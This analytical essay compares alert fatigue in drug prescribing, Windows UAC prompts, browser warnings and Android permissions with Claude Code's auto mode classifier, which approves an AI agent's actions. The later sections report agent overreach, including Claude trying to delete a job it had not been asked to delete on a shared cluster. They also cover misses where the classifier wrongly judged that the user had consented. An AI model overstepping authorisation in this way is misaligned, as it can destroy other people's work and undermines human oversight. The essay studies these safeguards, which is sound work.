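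After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. A careful doctor who had checked the combination the first time would do the same, so the high rate doesn't necessarily show fatigue. Her mistake, if she made one, would be missing a change in the patient's condition since then. Software that stored her response and repeated the alert only after a relevant change would spare her most of the repeats.

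### Removing alerts

Hospitals that want to remove useless alerts have to agree on which ones are useless. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists at Erasmus whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors frequently overrode. Their opinions differed, and she found few opportunities to turn alerts off safely. When she added each alert's level of seriousness to its text, doctors felt better informed but overrode more alerts than before.

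A Dutch attempt to reduce drug alerts cut their number sharply but did not make them more useful. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, and combining them can set off a dangerous rhythm. In 2007, after complaints about too many alerts for these combinations, the national drug database limited the alerts to drugs with a well-established risk. Nobody had measured how this would affect patients, so Van der Sijs and colleagues applied the new rules to the records of 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the old alerts, using electrocardiograms to identify who had been at risk.

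The new rules would have cut the alerts from 49 to 23, but they would have flagged only 7 of the 15 patients at risk. About 30% of alerts concerned a patient at risk both before and after the change, so discarding 26 alerts at random would have done about equally well, and clinicians would have had no more reason to heed the remaining alerts. The rules did no better because they considered only the drugs, while the danger also depends on the patient's age, sex, kidney function and heart disease. The prescribing system had each patient's age and sex but did not use them. The study was small, and it measured risk by a change on an electrocardiogram because the dangerous heart rhythm itself is rare.

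A falling override rate does not show that filtering out alerts has worked. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that nobody ever accepted, they would then accept 70 of 500. The override rate would fall to 86% even if they read the alerts no more carefully than before.

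A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units avoided this problem by counting the drug combinations that patients actually received. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) describe its "stepped-wedge" design in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. Units switched to the new system at different times, in random order, and their doctors then received alerts only for interactions that were highly relevant in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, which summarises the results for 9,887 patients, reports that the change reduced the number of high-risk combinations patients received by 12–14%. Doctors also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients left intensive care sooner. Ameen Abu-Hanna, a professor of medical informatics at Amsterdam UMC, credits "fewer and more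 relevant alerts" in Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU*. This is the best evidence that removing alerts can make prescribing safer, although the trial's main result was a count of high-risk combinations, which do not always injure the patient, rather than a count of injuries.

### Letting software choose the alerts

Machine learning could in principle tailor alerts to each case instead of removing whole categories. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (2020) describes an early model that hid shingles vaccination reminders it classified as low-value, including those that clinicians were unlikely to accept. In a six-week pilot, clinicians saw 42.2% fewer of these reminders and ordered slightly fewer vaccines. Filtering alerts by what clinicians are likely to accept is risky because the model can learn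 their bad habits as well as their good judgement. If doctors have stopped reading a valid warning, such a filter will hide it, and the lower override rate will look like an improvement.

Newer systems look for prescriptions that seem wrong for the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested one called MedGuard, which raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, a far higher share than in most studies of rule-based systems. But some accepted alerts only led the doctor to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which may not change what the patient takes. The study also had no comparison group, and acceptance rates do not measure harm to patients.

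Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared another system, MedAware, with its older rule-based alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware raised close to 100 times fewer alerts and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure is probably per alert. Doctors on an internal medicine ward accepted 43% of MedAware's alerts, so if the figure were a total, they would have acted on only about 1 in 2,000 of the older alerts. If it is per alert, the total number of prescribing changes fell by roughly nine tenths. The lost changes may all have been trivial, but showing that would require checking what happened to those patients.

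MedAware also finds problems that rules miss. At two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. The harm these alerts might have prevented was estimated to cost more than $60 per alert, but the estimate was not based on a count of patients spared.

A hospital can also keep the alerts and change how forcefully they interrupt. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%, so turning an alert into a reminder there had nearly the same effect as removing it. The levels covered different kinds of problem, however, so force may not explain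 all of the difference between them.

This evidence is weakest on patient harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that the evidence for ranking alerts by severity, or suppressing them with machine learning, comes from single-site feasibility studies.

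It is hard to tell what patients lose when alerts disappear, partly because it is unclear how much the alerts helped. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed seven randomised trials and one other study, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly influenced prescribing, but the odds of the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent fell by only 14%, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

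Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of prescribing alerts in general. Of the 10 studies that reported patient outcomes, 7 found a benefit. For interaction alerts, Holbrook and colleagues' result deserves more weight, because they combined the sizes of the effects, mostly from randomised trials, while a count of favourable studies ignores how large or certain each effect was. A hospital that removes many interaction alerts is therefore not giving up a large proven benefit, but it still has to check that it keeps the few that matter.

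### Following faulty AI advice

Doctors respond differently when a machine offers a diagnosis. In a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

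| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the radiologists were almost equally accurate whatever their experience, so a hospital that tested them only with a reliable system would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misread most of those images. The exact rates may not apply to real products, since the AI was simulated and wrong on 30% of the later images.

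Experience protected readers more in a smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with these false markings unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the markings. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times.

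Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

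Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If these scores cover all six cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. But 20 hours of training did not fully protect them from the effects of faulty advice.

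A later trial tested a more specific warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks and, for each case, saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors.

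A traffic light that changes from case to case can show a doctor where to focus, unlike the constant "Verify" in the flight simulator. But the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figures. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than a natural mistake that all of them would make.

The format of a model's explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which doctors did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format.

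Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying its assessments wholesale, but it does not show how they would have responded to a serious error.

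### Why doctors ignore alerts but follow advice

How accurate each system had been explains part of the difference. Doctors learn from daily experience that most alerts are useless, while the radiologists in the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Both groups kept judging the system by its past accuracy, so they missed the exceptions.

Timing and effort probably matter too. A drug alert arrives after the doctor has chosen the drug, so heeding it means undoing a decision. Reminders can also be badly timed. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that when they opened a patient's chart with a specific goal, an alert about something else was not a priority. A suggested diagnosis arrives while the doctor is still deciding, and accepting it completes the decision. In each case, people tend to give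 the easiest response. At a coding agent's approval prompt, the easiest response is to approve, since refusing means finding another way to do the task.

People are also more likely to defer when a machine's advice seems to reflect more knowledge of the question than they have. The least experienced radiologists followed bad suggestions most often. In Ancker and colleagues' records, nurse practitioners accepted fewer than 1 in 100 drug alerts, but they were still more than four times as likely as doctors to accept one, possibly because they have less training in pharmacology.

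## Prompts in Windows, browsers and phones

Windows, web browsers and phones show prompts similar to drug alerts, but most of their users know little about computer security, whereas doctors have studied pharmacology. The companies that make these products encountered approval fatigue years before coding agents existed, and looked for ways to prompt users less often. Researchers later tried having a model decide for the user.

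### What Windows Vista asked

Before Windows Vista, most people used their home PCs with full administrator rights, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which limited even administrators to ordinary rights until a program needed more. Windows then dimmed the screen and showed a prompt to allow or cancel the operation. People with ordinary accounts needed an administrator's password to continue, which let parents and employers control what others installed.

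In October 2008, Fathi, who was then in charge of developing the core of Windows, published Microsoft's usage data in *User Account Control*. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, and the share later fell to a third. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts at first and 91% after Vista's first major update. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they were. A laboratory study gave better evidence, because only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all.

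About 40% of the prompts came from Windows itself. Users had to confirm that they wanted to open the device manager or turn off the firewall, and one complained of being asked about "what I just told the computer to do". Running a program downloaded with Internet Explorer often produced two prompts in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

The prompts worked better on software developers, who were used to writing programs that assumed administrator rights whether or not the programs needed them. Once every such program set off a prompt, developers had a reason to fix it. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Some of the fall may have come from people installing less software as their machines aged. Still, by annoying customers, the prompts seem to have pushed developers to write safer software, even though many users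 never read them.

### Windows 7 stops asking about itself

Windows 7 offered four settings for these prompts, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* described before the public test version came out. Users could keep Vista's behaviour or turn the prompts off. Under the new default, prompts appeared only when a program that wasn't part of Windows requested administrator rights. The fourth setting worked the same way but didn't dim the screen.

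Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* explains which components could get administrator rights without prompting the user. Each needed the digital signature used for code shipped with Windows and had to be in a folder that ordinary users could not modify. Microsoft also had to mark most of them as eligible. It marked Task Manager but not the command prompt, because the command prompt can run any script and few people need it with administrator rights. Windows approved these requests based on where the program came from, without checking what the action would do.

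When Microsoft chose the exemptions, it considered whether outside developers could come to depend on them by accident or with little effort. It refused a popular request to let users choose which programs to exempt out of the same concern, because developers might then have stopped fixing their software.

Critics of the test version objected that malicious software already on a PC could exploit the exemptions to gain administrator rights or turn off later warnings without the user seeing a prompt. Computerwoche's *Microsoft caves in, will change Windows 7 UAC* reports that Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng published a demonstration that silently disabled UAC.

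Microsoft first replied in February 2009, when another executive, DeVaan, argued in *Update on UAC* that this was not a vulnerability because the malicious software had to get onto the machine first, and other parts of Windows were there to stop it. He wrote that UAC "is not a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that software should not be able to cross without permission. Russinovich later added that the prompt was mainly for convenience. If people had needed to switch accounts for administrative tasks, he argued, most would have switched once and never switched back, and developers would have had no reason to change their programs. He also pointed out that malicious software could get through even when Windows showed a prompt, and that it could steal or delete all of a user's files without administrator rights.

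This position is coherent, but Microsoft had given users a different impression. A few months earlier, Fathi wrote that UAC forces malicious software "to show itself" and get approval before it can harm the system. Russinovich himself conceded that the prompt "looks and smells like a security feature".

DeVaan had some evidence that showing fewer prompts was harmless. Microsoft gave half of a group of test users the old setting and half the new one. Sessions with more than two prompts, which irritated people, made up about 1 in 7 with the old setting and 1 in 24 with the new. The two groups picked up malicious software at about the same rate. But DeVaan did not say how many people took part, and he counted only infections that Microsoft's security program had cleaned up. Attackers also had little reason yet to target the exemptions in an unreleased version of Windows.

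Microsoft soon conceded one point. Its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that changing the UAC setting would itself require confirmation, and compared this to entering an old password before choosing a new one. This prompt is easy to justify because it protects all the others and barely interrupts users, most of whom change the setting at most once.

The exemptions lasted much longer. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) acknowledges that malicious software can exploit them, and introduces a feature that removes them all. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* explains that, with the feature on, users must authorise every administrative operation, and the extra rights disappear when the program that needed them closes. Both documents call this a security boundary. Microsoft then withdrew the feature because of a reliability problem, and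 began rolling it out again in August 2026, switched off by default. *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) describes it as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Unless someone turns it on, Windows 11 still approves many of its own components' requests without asking the user.

### Do people always click through?

Many security specialists came to believe that users will click through any warning that stands between them and what they want. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this with records of more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to users in mid-2013. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site:

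| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate: the browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings, so the general claim that users ignore warnings is false. The users had all agreed to share data with the browser's maker, so they may have been less cautious than average. If so, the proportion of all users who ignored the warnings was even lower.

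Nearly all of the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so clicking through was almost always a mistake, and these rates are close to real miss rates. UAC's 89% was only an approval rate. The warnings were also rare. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three over the five-week study. Turning back from a website is also usually a minor inconvenience, while refusing a UAC prompt may mean giving up on a program the user has just decided to install.

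Certificate warnings were much less reliable, because a legitimate but badly configured site can trigger one. That helps explain why people ignored them more often, but not why Chrome's users did so twice as often as Firefox's. One likely reason is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who heeds the warning on one site but ignores it on another, which she visits nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although she made the same choices in both. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

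Requiring more clicks did not seem to deter people from bypassing warnings. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users bypassed it more often. Firefox required three clicks to bypass a certificate warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, probably because they had made up their minds before they started clicking.

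Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful either. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux has fewer problems with malware, but it doesn't protect people who type a password into a fake site. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so skilled users aren't always less careful. Still, expertise may not make developers read the prompts from their coding agents.

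### Signs of fading attention

Chrome users responded fastest to the certificate warnings they saw most, as one would expect if repetition wears down attention. The most common kind, which appears when the browser does not recognise the certificate's issuer, made up 56% of the total. Users clicked through 81.8% of these, and about half of the clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings. Users clicked through 57.4% of those, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

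These timings fit the theory of habituation, but they come from comparing different warnings, not from following the same person over time. People may pay more attention to an expired certificate because it appears on a site that used to work. Some users were clearly thinking about their choices, since they unticked the box in about a fifth of the cases where Firefox offered to remember an exception permanently. But people opened Chrome's further explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

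Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Whalen and Inkpen in which 16 people browsed the web normally, and none looked at the lock icon that indicates a secure connection. But the icon does not interrupt anyone, and the result does not show whether people had stopped noticing it or had never looked at it.

Phone users have described losing interest in warnings over time. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions once, on the final page before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install apps on their own phones. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten did not know it was there. Three of those who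 ignored it said they used to look but had stopped. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

Reading the list would not have helped most people much. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. One permission let an app make phone calls, and appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents knew that it allowed calls, but almost as many thought that the app could charge purchases to their credit card. (The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers contained something correct.)

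Even so, a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a specific time when permissions had put them off an app. Felt and colleagues suggested that this attentive minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing. Reviews could work for an app with a million users, because one careful user can warn the rest, but they offer less protection from a command that a coding agent has just written for one person's project.

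### A classifier that answers for the user

Later versions of Android asked the user for a permission when an app first tried to use it, then applied the same answer to every later request, even if circumstances had changed. For example, someone might let an app use her location to give directions, and the app could collect it the next day for advertising.

Phones in one study logged 96 million sensitive requests in six weeks, far too many to ask users about each one. For that study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to predict how each user would answer. The classifier, the closest forerunner of today's automated approvers, was meant to allow or deny most requests itself and refer uncertain cases to the user.

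The researchers modified the phones of 131 people to get examples to learn from. About once a day, each phone picked a recent request and asked its owner whether she would have allowed it. The 4,224 answers had no effect on the apps, and the prompt made this clear. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the requests, perhaps partly because refusing could not break anything.

The classifier's most useful inputs were the user's earlier answers in similar situations, the type of data requested and whether the app was visible on the screen. It also used the time of day and which app the person was using, since people might be warier about a request that arrives while they are checking their bank account. The researchers had hoped that general habits would reveal people's preferences, so they also recorded web browsing, phone calls and how people locked their screens. These habits helped somewhat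 with new users, but added little once the classifier had the details of the request.

The classifier made many fewer errors than Android's existing methods. An error here is an answer that differs from the user's own, and the figures are medians across users:

| Method | Prompts per user during the study | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow everything after installation | 0 | 75% |
| Ask on first use and repeat the answer | 12 | 15.4% |
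| Classifier trained on randomly selected answers | 24 | 7.8% |
| Classifier trained on first-use answers | 12 | 3.2% |

Wrongly allowing a request is worse than wrongly denying one, because the user can grant a denied request later but cannot take back data that an app has already received. Asking on first use wrongly released data in about 10% of decisions, compared with 4.2% for the version of the classifier with a 7.8% error rate.

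The best result, 3.2%, is less impressive than it looks because just over half of the participants were easy to predict. These participants, whom Wijesekera and colleagues call "Defaulters", allowed at least 90% of requests or denied at least 90%, whatever the circumstances. Because they are the majority, they largely determine the median. The others, called "Contextuals", varied their answers with the situation. For them, asking on first use was wrong 35.5% of the time, and the classifier cut those errors by 43%, which leaves it wrong about one time in five. An automated approver's accuracy matters most for this group, because a simple rule does not work for them.

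### Asking when unsure, and correcting mistakes

The classifier gave each prediction a probability, and the researchers treated anything below 60% as too uncertain to act on. After 12 prompts, 121 of the 131 users had no uncertain predictions. For the other ten, all Contextuals, an average of 17.6% of predictions were uncertain.

Escalating uncertain decisions helps only if the user has time to answer the prompts. Earlier research found that apps made one sensitive request every 15 seconds. At that rate, escalating 17.6% of decisions would prompt the user about every 85 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the prompts for such users and accepting more errors, or going back to asking on first use.

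Users could correct the classifier by answering further prompts. Their phones would send the new answers to a server, which would update the model and send it back, so the model could adapt when users changed their minds. In a simulation of this method, the classifier matched users' decisions 93.8% of the time. But the method is weakest against confident mistakes, because the system prompts users only when its confidence is low. To correct a confident mistake, a user would have to find out what the classifier had allowed and have some way to object.

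### What a user would click and what is safe

The classifier's 3.2% error rate means that 96.8% of its decisions matched what users said they wanted, not that those decisions were safe. That is a reasonable standard for privacy, because whether a weather app should know someone's location depends largely on how that person feels about it, and two people can disagree without either being wrong.

Matching the user's own answers is a poor standard for malicious software, which almost nobody wants, even if they click "allow". If a user approves everything, a classifier that perfectly predicted her answers would have an error rate of zero by that standard but would miss 100% of malicious software. It would also learn her misunderstandings, such as confusing permission to make phone calls with permission to charge a credit card. The hospital model that hid reminders clinicians were likely to ignore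 carried a similar risk.

Judging safety requires evidence about the action itself. The browsers' malware warnings relied on a list of dangerous sites maintained by Google, rather than on what the user had clicked before. Windows 7 used a cruder substitute, trusting programs because of their origin. A system that judges safety must also account for attempts to deceive it, but Wijesekera and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to exploit how the classifier made decisions.

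An approver that judged only safety would miss actions that do no damage but exceed what the user authorised. An automated approver for a coding agent, such as the classifier in Claude Code, therefore needs information on both what an action could damage and what this user has authorised. Past clicks on permission prompts are weak evidence of either, since users approve almost everything.

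## Claude Code: from asking the user to asking a classifier

Claude Code runs in a terminal or code editor, where it reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user before changing anything. Most sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether risky actions can go ahead. This classifier follows written rules about which actions are dangerous and checks the user's messages for evidence that she authorised them, whereas the phone classifier built by Wijesekera and colleagues learned to predict what each user would click.

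### Ways round the prompts

Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called these defaults "purposefully conservative". Users could avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance, or by using bypass mode, which turns off almost every check. The option that starts bypass mode is named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Even so, Anthropic reported that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

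Many allow-rules were almost as permissive. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written such a rule for shell commands, and that share was rising by about a percentage point a week. A few rules allowed any command. Far more allowed anything run through Python or Node, two common programming tools, which is nearly the same because a short script can delete or upload whatever the user can.

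These habits complicate the comparison between auto mode and manual approval. For someone who had been using bypass mode, the classifier adds a check rather than replacing a human one. Someone with a broad rule allowing Python commands also gains a check, because Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode and restores them when she leaves it. Only users who had been reading their approval prompts could lose protection by switching to auto mode.

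Auto mode went from an optional preview to the usual starting point in about six months, as Anthropic's weekly summaries and later notices record:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Preview on the Team plan, for users who switch it on |
| May | Available on the Pro plan |
| June | Available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services |
| 10 July | Available to all users |
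| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 and 28 September | Default in terminals and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider |
| 22 October | Company announces it as the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, from the following week |

In August, large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic has since extended the default in Claude Code to every plan, according to a change log entry of 28 September, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms this for the version of 12 November. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Administrators elsewhere can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. In the October announcement, which concerned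 Claude's other apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default there.

By contrast, scripts that run Claude Code unattended start in manual mode by default. Anthropic made auto mode the default for some of these runs in late September, then reversed the change on 16 October. Because no one is available to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance.

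### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows actions that only read information, as well as edits to files in the project folder. The user can inspect those edits afterwards and can usually undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of a project. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Edits to certain sensitive files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings, also go to the classifier.

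The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and a list of Claude's actions other than simple lookups. It does not receive Claude's explanations of those actions, or the contents of files and web pages that Claude has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive justification could not sway the decision, and removed the file and web contents because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. A drawback is that if Claude tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the number up or made it up.

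The company also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it received Claude's text and the results of its actions, it performed worse on a test of overreach. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions. But it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because a list of commands can show that something is about to be deleted but not whether anyone wanted that.

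Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the same model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass at the first stage, which keeps the check fast and limits the compute it uses.

The default rules block actions such as mass deletions from cloud storage, changes to live systems, turning off security logs and sending private data to outside services. They make exceptions for routine cases, such as installing software packages the project already lists. The classifier then considers what the user asked for, and treats anything Claude does on its own initiative as unauthorised. In one incident at the company, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude searched a shared computing cluster for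 the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode's rules would block this, because the user had not identified that job and it might have belonged to someone else.

Users can lift many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users who want to allow a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, must name the branch (the particular copy of the project) that Claude may overwrite. Writing only "you can force-push" is not enough. Their permission normally covers that action once. Users can't lift blocks in the most serious category, which includes sending code or passwords to an outside service, by giving permission in the conversation. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

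Prohibitions are easier to express. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until she says otherwise, even if Claude thinks the reason has passed. But the limit lasts only while the message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may leave it out when it summarises a long conversation to save space. To guarantee the block, the user has to write a rule that forbids the command.

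### When the user gets a say

A block doesn't usually interrupt the user. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. She can also open a list of recent blocks and approve a blocked action for another attempt. If the classifier fails to return an answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

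Auto mode escalates decisions more narrowly than the system planned for phones. The phone classifier would have referred decisions to the user whenever its confidence was low, while auto mode refers them to her after repeated blocks. If auto mode's classifier narrowly decides to allow an action, the action runs and she never learns that the decision was close. She therefore can't apply her knowledge of the project to the cases where it would help most.

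Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That suits people who want to leave it running, but it gives the classifier less evidence of what they have consented to. If a user says "clean this up" and then answers two questions about what she meant, her answers show fairly clearly what she has authorised. Without those answers, the classifier has to judge Claude's actions from "clean this up" alone.

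By default, Claude Code still asks the user, rather than the classifier, when it recognises a command that would delete her home folder, the project's main folder or a similarly important location. In a terminal, if she does not respond within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and Claude continues with something else. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further commands of this kind without asking. This keeps the main advantage of prior approval, that the command does not run if the user is away, without leaving the agent idle until she returns. The prompt appears only for commands that Claude Code recognises, and there are other ways to delete a folder.

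### The March tests: 0.4% and 17%

The day after auto mode's launch, Anthropic published error rates from three tests. The first measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The second used 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. The third used 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| | False alarms on real actions | Misses on real overreach | Misses on artificial data leaks |
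| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm rate is impressively low. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, three of them dangerous, an approver with the combined rates would wrongly block about four of the 997 harmless requests and stop two or three of the dangerous ones.

The second stage keeps false alarms low by reversing some of the first stage's blocks, including some that were correct. An action that passes the first stage never reaches the second, so 6.6 of the 17 percentage points of missed overreach come from the first stage. The other 10.4 points, about three fifths of the misses, must be actions that the first stage blocked and the second allowed. Users are interrupted far less often as a result, but the second stage's longer reasoning did not make the classifier better at catching overreach.

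In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project) as consent to a force push, even though the cleanup may not require one and the user didn't mention it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

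People make this mistake too. A colleague told to "sort out the old files" may delete something the speaker wanted to keep. Whether he was careless depends on what else the speaker had said and how hard the files would be to replace. The classifier has to make the same judgment from a few typed sentences. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Permission must now name both the action and what makes it dangerous, a requirement meant to address this weakness. However, the August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreach, so it is unclear how much the requirement helps.

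The 17% figure is also imprecise because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, so it would leave out an agent that changed a setting nobody checked. The classifier might do better or worse on such cases.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for both groups.

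### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The best evidence for the change comes from Anthropic's study of 1,053 professional testers. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

The company published both totals, along with the number of commands that only the classifier or only the tester stopped. The other figures follow by subtraction:

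| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

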